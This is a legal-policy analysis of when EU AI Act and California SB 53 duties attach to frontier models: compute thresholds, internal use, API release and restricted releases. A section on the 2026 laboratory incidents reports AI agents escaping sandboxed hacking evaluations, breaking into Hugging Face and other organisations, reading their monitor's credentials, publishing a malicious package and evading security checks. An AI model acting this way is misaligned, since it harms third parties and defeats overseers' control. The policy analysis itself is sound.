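A model can also become more capable after training if its operator lets it work longer on each request, for example by reasoning at length or by trying many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, extra compute per request can make up for an even larger reduction in training. These are rough figures from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes, but by that estimate a model trained with 10^24 operations could sometimes match one trained with 10^26.

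None of the thresholds in the table includes this compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a measure that combines the logarithms of training compute and the compute used to run the model. This measure would track capability more closely but would be a poor trigger for duties at training, because the compute used to run the model depends on later choices by operators and customers. The developer may not know that amount when training starts, and anyone holding the weights can increase it afterwards. Using the loophole costs the operator money on every request, whereas a developer pays for training once.

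### Whether compute still tracks capability

Researchers now mostly agree that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that training compute does not determine capability for the most advanced models, but would keep thresholds as a first screen. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before release. They find that larger runs have reliably made models better at predicting text, but that compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. In one of their examples, researchers trained a large open model to prefer better answers, using about 5×10^20 operations on top of the original 4×10^25. This raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, but the added compute was far too small to affect any threshold.

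Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3×10^25 in a year at the slowest rate and 1.7×10^24 at the fastest, which is below the EU threshold. The paper concludes that thresholds must fall if it becomes possible to train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than they allow.

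Erben and colleagues recommend the opposite for the EU, raising its threshold to 10^26 so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice similarly assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 by August 2026 ranged from dozens to about two thousand, which made them almost useless for planning. Past counts also conflict, since Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 such models in Epoch AI's database in December 2024, more than the roughly 18 in the May 2026 count that CSIS cites.

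The two recommendations suit laws with different aims. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so it makes sense for its threshold to rise as those models grow. SB 53 addresses fixed harms, such as expert help with a biological weapon or an accident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A model doesn't become less able to cause those harms when a rival trains a larger one. Given that aim, California's threshold should fall as training methods improve, unless defences improve as quickly. Lowering it would bring in older models and smaller companies, which is presumably part of why legislatures prefer to leave it unchanged.

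CCIA, a technology trade association, raises a related objection in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). It argues that small companies can build models as risky as those of large developers, and that others can make a model more dangerous by modifying it later. CCIA opposed both states' bills, but its argument would equally support covering more companies.

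An early draft of SB 1047 tried to account directly for progress in training methods. It would also have covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, including many distilled models. But developers can calculate compute before a training run and have to guess at performance, so they would have been less sure whether the law applied. The final bill dropped the provision. In the EU, the Commission can classify individual models below the compute threshold as systemic-risk models if their capabilities or impact are equivalent. SB 53 includes no such power, and only the legislature can change its threshold.

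### The objection that training harms nobody

A model that stays on its developer's servers and answers no requests has not hurt anyone, and many models are never released. Obligations triggered by training therefore fall partly on research that would never have led to a release, and they require judgments about a model that doesn't exist yet. These are good reasons not to make developers prove before a training run that the resulting model will be safe.

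This argument is weaker against lighter duties. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so California accepts that harm can begin before release. Developers save copies of the weights throughout a run, and a thief who takes a late copy gets most of the finished model's capabilities, so security is useful only if it is in place by the time those late copies are saved. Filing a notice of planned compute would cost almost nothing compared with the run itself, which Pistillo and Villalobos put at around $100 million for 10^26 operations.

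That cost also keeps most academic research below the American thresholds for now, but this protection will shrink as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 guarded against this by requiring a cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations, but SB 53 has no cost test for becoming a frontier developer. New York exempts universities, though the exemption does not cover small companies or independent research groups.

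The case for training as a trigger is strongest for notice and security obligations, which a company can meet before it knows what the model can do. The company can't test for dangerous capabilities until there is a model to test, and by then its own staff may already be using it.

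## Using a model inside the company that built it

The first people to use a new model are normally the employees of the company that trained it. A law whose duties begin at release doesn't cover this internal use. A company could let its researchers, programmers and security team use its strongest model for six months without releasing it, and it would have no duties under such a law, however dangerous the model was.

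OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Staff can now do much more with an unreleased model, because companies give models access to code, computers and internal documents and use them to help build the next model. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

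METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated the same month that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. If the estimate is right, six months of internal use now covers about as much progress as a year did then, and the release date has become a worse guide to when a risk begins.

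### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act does not mention internal use by name, and much of the dispute about internal use arises because the Act treats models and systems separately. A system is a model plus what people need to use it, such as a chat window, tools and access to files. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place a model or a system on the market, and to providers that put a system into service, which includes supplying it for their "own use in the Union". The Act has no equivalent rule for putting a model into service.

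This is probably because the definition of putting into service depends on an "intended purpose". A finished system has one, such as reviewing code, whereas a general-purpose model is a component that companies can build into many systems. The distinction matters because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk falls on providers of models. If the Act covered Firm A's in-house coding tool but not the model inside it, Firm A would have few duties, since the heaviest duties for systems concern high-risk uses and do not start until December 2027.

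Pistillo, of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that could bring internal use within the Act. The most natural reading relies on the term "putting into service". When Firm A connects its model to a coding tool and opens the tool to engineers in its Dublin office, it supplies a system for its own use in the Union. The definition of a system does not distinguish between customers and staff, and the Act covers foreign providers as well as European ones.

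Pistillo also considers a broad reading of "placing on the market". The Act requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but the supply can be free of charge, and another EU regulation defines the same phrase to include use in a trader's own business. On this reading, Firm A would place its system on the market when its European staff started working with it. Pistillo doubts that this fits the natural meaning of the words, and the reading would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

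Article 2(1)(b) of the AI Act covers "deployers" in the Union. A deployer under the Act is anyone who uses an AI system under its own authority, which differs from the meaning of "deploy" in SB 53. Firm A could be a deployer of its own tool in Dublin even if it built the tool in Texas. This would bring Firm A within the Act as a user, but it wouldn't oblige it to assess the model, since that duty belongs to the model's provider.

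Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if the system's output is used inside it. If the model designs experiments in Texas and Firm A's staff in Dublin run them, those staff have used the output in the Union, even if they never had access to the model. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the Act by cutting off its European offices' access to the model. The company could still avoid it by also withholding the results from those offices, which would disrupt little of its work if it has few staff there.

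### Getting from the system to the model

A company that wanted to keep its model outside the Act could point to three passages. Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing models on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the model duties start when a model is placed on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market from the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

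Pistillo's best reply relies on another sentence of recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff seldom work with a bare model, because they need an interface, and a model that does research also needs tools, computing power and permissions. So once Firm A's Dublin engineers have the coding tool, the system is in service, the model inside it counts as on the market, and the model duties apply. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be odd, because the Act would cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

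The argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but do not let recitals override them. Pistillo relies on this rule himself when he rejects a generous reading of recital 109, which concerns research use. A court could decide that the legislature deliberately left models out of the rule on putting into service, and that a recital cannot add them. Article 3(63) doesn't settle the question, because its exclusion ends when the provider places the model on the market, and the dispute is about when that happens.

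### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Firm A can't use this exemption for a model that also drafts contracts for its legal department, or for one that it trained in order to sell.

The harder case is a model that Firm A builds only to do AI research and never releases. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which stays within the Act. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memo, borrows a test from EU chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions at laboratory scale and does not aim to develop a product. A model that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study the flaw would probably count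 as scientific research, while one that designs Firm A's next commercial model probably would not. The Commission could still decide that some very large research projects count as science.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. If only a release can end the exemption, it covers all six months of Firm A's in-house use. Apollo Research thinks the exemption ends at the first deployment, including in-house deployment, so it covers earlier experiments and tests but not months of daily work. The text supports this reading for systems, because putting a system into service includes the provider's own use. For models, the answer again depends on the disputed sentence in recital 97. It is also unsettled whether the exemption covers some activities, such as later rounds of training.

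### Recital 97's exemption and Firm A's six months

Even if the Act does cover internal use, recital 97 exempts some of it. The model duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect the rights of individuals.

The Commission's guidelines reverse these conditions. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it in internal processes that are essential for a third-party service or that affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites this example to support his wide reading, but quotes only the words "used for internal processes", without the conditions. The full example confirms that internal use counts when it meets either condition and suggests that it doesn't count otherwise.

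Suppose Firm A already sells an older model through an API while its staff use the new one. The two conditions would plausibly apply to its six months as follows.

| Internal use of the new model | Essential to a product or service for others? | Affects people's rights? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on how the model behaves | No | No | Probably |
| Writing code to train the next model | Debatable | Probably not | Unclear |
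| Detecting attacks on the existing API service | Yes, if the service depends on it | Possibly, if it reads customers' data | Probably not |
| Screening job applicants in Europe | No | Yes | No |

The second row matters most for AI research, and the recital offers the least guidance on it. Firm A can say that the new model is useful rather than essential, because its engineers could train the next model without it. That is plausible in the first month. By the sixth, the engineers may have reorganised their work around the model and be unable to meet a release date without it. The use would then have become essential gradually, with no particular day on which the duties began.

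The condition about rights has a different problem, which is that a company can stop meeting it by accident. If an internal agent escaped and copied strangers' personal data, Firm A's use would have affected their rights, and the firm might lose the exemption. It would then have a duty to assess the risk of such an accident, which it should have done beforehand. A cautious company would therefore have to comply from the start instead of assuming, as a careless one could, that the exemption applied.

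If Firm A later releases the model in Europe, the rules still partly cover the months of internal use. Providers have to assess and reduce systemic risk over the model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. The code of practice also asks signatories to report how they have used a model to develop other models. The gap is therefore widest for models that a company never releases. For models released later, the main problem is that the Commission may have no authority to intervene during the internal use.

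In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (published on the legal site Lawfare in September), Andrš (2026) agrees with Pistillo that the Act may cover models that a company never releases, but she is more cautious. According to Apollo Research's summary of his memo, Pistillo proposes a general rule that internal deployment triggers the Act unless a narrow exemption applies. Andrš warns companies not to assume that what stays in-house is out of scope.

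They also start from different cases. Pistillo mostly discusses employees using a model for work. Andrš begins with the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the main model was one that OpenAI was evaluating and had made available only internally. This case is harder for Pistillo's reading, which exempts testing before internal deployment. Under that reading, a regulator would have to show that OpenAI had already started using the model for work.

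### The laboratory incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in and incidents at Anthropic led to the first test of whether the Commission can enforce the Act against a model in the laboratory. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. One of its teams noticed in late May that models were getting out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The models later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.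 Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the Hugging Face incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident primarily to the research model, which it describes as comparable in scale to Sol, and says the models were operating "under reduced safeguards".

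Sol seems to have reached the public during these events. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, and Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave 9 July as the date for public access. Many of the key events happened between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The research model was never on the market.

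After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a contractor's test environment was connected by mistake. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package to win its exercise, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The other two models were Opus 4.7 and a research prototype that Anthropic does not plan to release generally. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic does not say whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were on the market when it tested them.

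OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an account of the Euronews report. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the office's questions to leading developers include whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

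Lawyers dispute whether the Commission has any authority here. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say an agent had been put into service because it had escaped. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and the incident did affect customers in the EU.

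The official's theory is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act, under which a provider places a model on the market by supplying it for others to use. A model that breaks into a company's servers may affect the market, but nobody has supplied it.

The Commission has a better case over Sol. If Sol was on the EU market by 9 July, OpenAI owed security and incident-reporting duties for it from that date at the latest, and the Act's lifecycle duties could also cover OpenAI's own tests. The Commission might extend these duties to the research model if both models came from the same large pre-training run, because its guidelines would then treat them as one model. Their similar scale doesn't establish that they did. If they were separate models, The Next Web's conclusion is probably right, and the incident-reporting duty may not cover the research model, which did most of the damage.

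The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory, the Commission would not have to treat an escape as a release, but it would still have to show that the exemption for research and testing does not apply.

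### California names internal use

Most of this argument does not arise under SB 53, because the law expressly mentions internal use. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models. Firm A has these duties during its six months even if it never releases the model.

Firm A must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. On the quarterly schedule, it would file about two summaries in six months. California's public records law does not apply to these summaries, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them. The public would see only the framework, from which Firm A may redact trade secrets and details whose release would weaken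 its security.

These duties are fairly light. The statute requires a summary of "any assessment" but doesn't specify what an assessment must contain, so a developer that tests superficially has little to send. The office can't order Firm A to stop using a model. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less owe no internal-use summaries, even if their models are just as capable.

SB 53 also requires frontier developers of any size to report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. Some kinds of incident count only if someone dies or is injured, and no one has reported a death or injury at Hugging Face. But an incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July events might qualify, since METR and Redwood Research, another safety group,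 found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies.

OpenAI could respond that this part of the definition excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. But this evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so OpenAI would have to argue that this included deceiving its monitors.

### Where evaluation ends and use begins

Both legal systems need a boundary between evaluating a model and using it. In Europe, this boundary helps determine when the testing exemption ends. In California, it affects which activities a developer has to assess as internal use.

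Staff evaluate a model to learn about it and use it to get work done, so purpose separates evaluation from use in clear cases, but some activities serve both purposes. A hacking exercise on a sealed network is an evaluation, and a model that writes code for Firm A's payment system is in use. But suppose 20 engineers try the new model on their normal work for two weeks and then report whether they prefer it to the old one. Firm A has evaluated the model, and its products now contain two weeks of code that the model wrote. A model can also be in use during the evaluation of another model, for instance when it grades a newer model's answers.

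A company's purpose in using a model is also a poor guide to the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic were both evaluating their models when those models broke into real companies. Such an evaluation can be riskier than ordinary office use, because testers switch off safeguards to measure the model's full ability and ask it to attack something. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did in the tests.

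A legislature could instead treat a model as in use once it can act on real systems or data. The engineers' trial would then count from the first day. But there would have been no warning under this rule in Anthropic's case, because neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew that the test environment had internet access. Somebody has to check the environment before the evaluation starts and monitor it from then on.

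It therefore makes sense to apply different duties at different times. A company can't complete a full risk assessment before it evaluates the model, because the evaluation supplies much of the evidence. But it can check whether a test network is sealed, and arrange for someone to read the logs, without knowing what the model can do. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion after its incidents, writing that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standards as any other system running its models. A duty to contain the model could start with the first test, and a duty to assess wider risks when staff start using it in their work.

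### Objections to regulating internal use

Duties on internal use could slow research. A developer may produce many versions of a model in a year, and Anthropic says it routinely tests prototypes like the one in its third incident. Fully assessing every version would delay a lot of work that endangers nobody. The GPL's protection of private use reflects a similar concern.

SB 53 limits the burden on developers by requiring periodic summaries instead of approval for each version. A legislature could also require a new assessment only when a model becomes much more capable or gets much wider access. Large developers already do some of this work. Pistillo notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included the ability to automate AI research in their safety policies, and some have published results for it.

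But a duty that is easy to meet may achieve little. OpenAI's models were reaching the internet in late May and broke into Hugging Face in July. A quarterly summary filed at the end of June might have mentioned the escapes, if OpenAI had recognised their importance by then, but the Office of Emergency Services could not have ordered the evaluation to stop. Preventing the break-in would have required a duty to act on the first alert.

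Trade secrets are another difficulty. A detailed report on an unreleased model could show competitors which research methods work and show thieves which weights are worth stealing. Filing the report confidentially avoids most of this risk if the office keeps its records secure, but then the public can't check the company's claims. Independent review is a possible compromise. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers could still see METR's conclusion, but they had to trust its reading of the redacted evidence.

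The objection about timing is harder to answer, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but internal use may grow from one researcher to the whole company without any announcement. SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively" in-house and leaves Firm A to judge when it has reached that point. A legislature could instead choose an event that company records would show, such as the first time the model can change the company's main code, or the first day that more than 100 employees have access. Firm A could avoid the second trigger by limiting access to 100 employees or fewer. A fixed date, such as 30 days after pre-training ends, would be harder to avoid, but it would also trigger duties for models that nobody was using.

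Regular reporting partly avoids this problem, because Firm A can describe every three months the models its staff are using. But a duty to assess a model before using it still needs a defined starting point. The best one is probably when the model gets access to important systems, because that access is closely related to the harm the model could do, and a company normally has to grant it deliberately.

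## Making a model available to others, including through an API

When Firm A opens its API after six months of internal use, people outside the firm can use the model for the first time, but they don't receive a copy. A law modelled on the GPL would therefore require nothing of Firm A at this point. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both treat opening the API much like publishing the weights. The original ASP loophole therefore doesn't recur for AI models, although both laws have other loopholes.

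### Placing a model on the EU market

The AI Act's trigger combines two definitions, which the European Commission sets out in its July 2025 guidelines. Making a model available means supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Placing it on the market means making it available there for the first time. The words "or use" cover access through an API, because a customer who sends requests to Firm A's servers is using the model without having a copy of it.

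The guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the market. In four, the developer gives someone outside the company a copy by putting the model in a software library, uploading it to a public repository, supplying it as a physical copy, or copying it onto a customer's servers. In another four, the developer can keep the weights, and people use the model through an API, a cloud computing service, a website chatbot or a mobile app. The ninth is internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

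A developer also places a model on the market when it releases the model in its own product, such as a chatbot or an app. If Firm A offered its model only through a finished chatbot, it would still place the model on the market on the day the chatbot opened to Europeans. It would then have to meet the duties for the model as well as any duties for the chatbot as a system.

The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that disagrees may have to argue its case in court. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the year as 2026, which is probably a slip rather than a sign of a revision.

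Under EU law, a provider can place a given model on the market only once. If Firm A publishes the weights a year after opening the API, the risk changes a great deal, but the model is already on the market and no new trigger applies. The EU relies instead on duties that continue after the first release.

### What "deploy" means in SB 53

SB 53's definition of "deploy", as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers giving any third party access to a frontier model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". "Use" covers access through an API or a chat website, and "copying" covers downloads. "Modification" covers customers fine-tuning the model, even if the altered weights stay on Firm A's servers, and "combination" covers firms building it into a product. The definition has no minimum number of users and doesn't mention payment, so giving one outside company free access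 can count as deployment.

The statute doesn't define "third party", and its definition of "deploy" doesn't mention affiliates, so it is unclear whether Firm A deploys a model by lending it to a sister company. Firm A probably doesn't deploy a model by storing the weights on servers rented from a cloud company, because the cloud company has no permission to use or alter them. The GPL settles a similar question with an express exception for contractors.

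| How people get access | Placed on the EU market? | Deployed under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Download of the weights | Yes | Yes |
| API or cloud service | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's own chatbot or app | Yes | Yes |
| Selected partners, for their own work | Yes, if for use in the Union | Yes |
| Outside testers only | Unclear | No |
| The developer's staff only | Disputed | No |

### What a developer must hand over at release

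SB 53 requires Firm A to publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, so it could post the report on the morning the API opens. Besides the product information and risk summaries described earlier, the report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the kinds of output the model produces. A large developer must also summarise the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. It can put all this in the system card, the long technical document that developers often publish with a model.

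If Firm A's tests show that the model gives substantial help with a cyberattack, SB 53 requires the firm to summarise that finding, but it doesn't set a level of risk above which a model can't be released. Firm A must follow its own framework, so the only such limit is whatever it wrote there.

The EU's code of practice is a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show compliance. Companies that have signed it give the AI Office their main risk document, a Safety and Security Model Report, before they place a systemic-risk model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The report explains which systemic risks the company identified, how it analysed them and what it did about them. Signatories also commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model's development, release or use, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.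 So the EU also lets companies set the criteria initially, but the AI Office can see their reasoning and later demand changes.

### How far the European duties reach

Article 55 of the AI Act places additional duties on providers of systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft. It must also assess and reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Because this includes development, the duty also applies before release.

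The Commission's guidelines describe this as continuous work, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Similarly, the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) treats model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle", and signatories must maintain safety measures over the same period. According to BCLP, they must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The European Commission says in its FAQ that such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

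The start of these duties is less clear for Firm A. According to the FAQ, they apply once a model has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has these when its training run passes 10^25 operations, which Firm A's run does early in training. But a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and Firm A has not done so at that point.

The two rules are consistent if Firm A later opens its API in Europe. It is then a provider, and the Commission can ask what risk work it did during training and internal use. If Firm A never markets the model, it may never have been a provider. Its legal position in the second month of training therefore depends on a decision it may not make for another year. A company that expects to sell in Europe has to do the work from the start, and an undecided company takes a risk by waiting.

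Two descriptions of the Act seem to conflict but can both be right, because one concerns the period its duties cover and the other concerns what triggers them. The Commission was describing the period when it told Tech Policy Press that the duties run from the start of pre-training until a model's retirement, as Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the trigger in its guide *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, which states that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

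The European Commission's older *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) uses recital 97 to add a third condition to the exemption for internal use: the model must not pose systemic risk. Firm A would not qualify, because its model is twenty times over the systemic-risk threshold. The coding tool in its Dublin office would then be enough to trigger the model duties.

The 2025 guidelines don't repeat that condition. The FAQ says internal use counts "at least" when it is essential to a service or affects people's rights, which allows for the stricter view without adopting it. The Commission could resolve much of the uncertainty by saying whether it still holds its 2024 position. Even then, a model used only by staff outside the Union would probably not be covered unless its output was used in the Union.

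### Keeping a model out of Europe

Firm A can avoid placing its model on the EU market by offering the API only outside the EU. It would lose its European customers, but blocking them is easy, since the company can refuse European billing addresses and network connections. If another company then built the model into a product sold in Europe, the model would still count as placed on the market under the guidelines. Firm A would be its provider unless it had clearly excluded such use, in which case the other company would be.

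Firm A gains less from blocking European users temporarily than from blocking them permanently. Suppose it opens the API in the United States in January and in Europe in July. Until July, the Commission has no European release to restrict. After July, Firm A's documentation and risk work must also cover the earlier months, so the delay postpones scrutiny but saves little work.

Europeans remain exposed in the meantime, because a criminal elsewhere can use the model to attack a hospital in Rotterdam. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell which models the Act covers. After the summer's laboratory incidents, the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the news site heise.

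The EU could close this loophole by covering any model whose output people use in the Union, as the Act already does for AI systems. The Act would then cover developers with no European customers, staff or assets, and the Commission would struggle to collect fines from them. The change might also discourage foreign companies from allowing even limited European use. Withheld models are less of a problem for California because SB 53's definition of "deploy" doesn't require the third party to be in the state. Still, it would be difficult to apply the law to a company with no connection to California.

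### Access for development or evaluation

SB 53 doesn't count giving outsiders access to a model as deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. This exclusion makes sense because a large developer's transparency report must describe to what extent outside evaluators were involved, and those evaluators often need the model before its release. Without the exclusion, giving them access would itself trigger the report.

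The word "primary" makes the exclusion harder to apply. Suppose Firm A gives 300 companies free access for four months and asks each to complete a questionnaire. Firm A wants to learn how the model performs, while the companies want to get their work done. The statute doesn't specify whose purpose counts. Its wording suggests that the developer's purpose in giving access does, and Firm A would control most of the evidence about that. The statute also doesn't limit how many companies can take part or for how long.

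If the exclusion applied, Firm A would owe no transparency report during those four months. Its confidential summaries on internal use might not cover the trial either, because work done by 300 other companies is not really internal. Firm A would still have to report serious incidents. A court might consider whether the companies paid, whether they could use the output commercially, and whether Firm A could have learned as much from a trial with ten companies.

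A legislature could set limits in advance, such as treating a model as deployed once anyone pays for access, more than 50 organisations have access, or 60 days pass. Some evaluators would need longer, so the time limit could exempt those whose contracts allow only testing. These limits would burden developers little. A short preview delays the report only briefly in any case. For example, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before the date given for its public release.

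The EU AI Act has no matching exclusion for outside users. It excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, but a free trial that lets European companies do ordinary work looks like supply for use. It is less clear whether giving the model to a laboratory that only tests it also counts, since testing is arguably a use but the laboratory isn't an ordinary customer.

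### New versions that count as old models

The Commission treats everything one provider develops from a single large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells later versions under new names. According to the FAQ, a release "happening now" may therefore still qualify for the grace period, which runs until August 2027 for models that were on the market by 2 August 2025.

Suppose a company put a model on the EU market in June 2025 and has kept training it since. In December 2026, it releases a version that is far better at hacking. If that version comes from the original pre-training run, the company can argue that the model duties don't apply for another eight months. Customers can't easily check this claim because, as the FAQ acknowledges, it may depend on technical details that the company has not published.

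The Commission chose this rule because developers alter models constantly and it could not find a good boundary between a new version and a new model. The loophole is temporary, and it doesn't cover a model that comes from a new pre-training run. After August 2027, the broad definition mostly helps the regulator, since a provider can't treat its risk work as finished when the first version goes on sale.

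California instead requires another transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. This covers a dangerous update regardless of which pre-training run it came from, but SB 53 doesn't define "substantially", so the developer first decides whether a change qualifies. The EU could set a compute threshold. The Commission already uses one-third of the original training compute as a guide for changes made by other companies, which would be about 6.7×10^25 operations for Firm A's model. A fixed threshold would be easier to check but would miss a dangerous skill added with little training.

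### Restricted release: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This restricted release falls between internal use and general sale and is a useful test of both definitions.

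If Mythos Preview was trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic deployed it under SB 53 in April, because it made the model available to third parties for use. Anthropic no doubt learned from the partner organisations' experience, but the stated purpose was to fix their software rather than to evaluate the model, so the exclusion for evaluation is a poor fit. The transparency report would therefore have been due when the first partner received access, just as it would for a public launch.

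Whether Anthropic placed the model on the EU market in April depends on where the organisations used it. Supplying it to one company for work in the EU would be enough if this was part of Anthropic's commercial activity, even if the company paid nothing. If every recipient used the model outside the EU, Anthropic did not place it on the EU market that month.

A later model, Mythos 5, complicates the European case. Anthropic had given it only to approved partners since June, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access in September after negotiations, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Giving a public agency access to a model for testing is probably not commercial supply. But the negotiations do not prove that Mythos 5 was off the EU market, because the Commission, rather than ENISA, has the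 legal power to demand access, and it may prefer to ask first.

Anthropic also launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use in June. If Fable 5 is on the EU market and shares a pre-training run with Mythos 5, the two would count as one model under the guidelines, and Mythos 5 would be on the EU market even if no European company could use it. If they came from separate runs, Mythos 5's status would depend on its own partners.

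It makes more sense to require the same risk assessment for restricted and general releases than to set lighter duties for restricted ones. The developer could still withhold details that would help an attacker. Companies tend to restrict the models that worry them most, and having few customers doesn't stop someone from stealing the weights. The argument for lighter duties is that a developer that knows every user can investigate misuse and cut people off, and that it has less reason to restrict a model if it owes the same duties either way.

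### How the EU has used its powers

Since August, the European Commission has been able to order a provider to reduce a model's risks or restrict its sale, as well as demand information, test models and ask for recalls. Its fines can reach €15 million even when that exceeds 3% of a provider's turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

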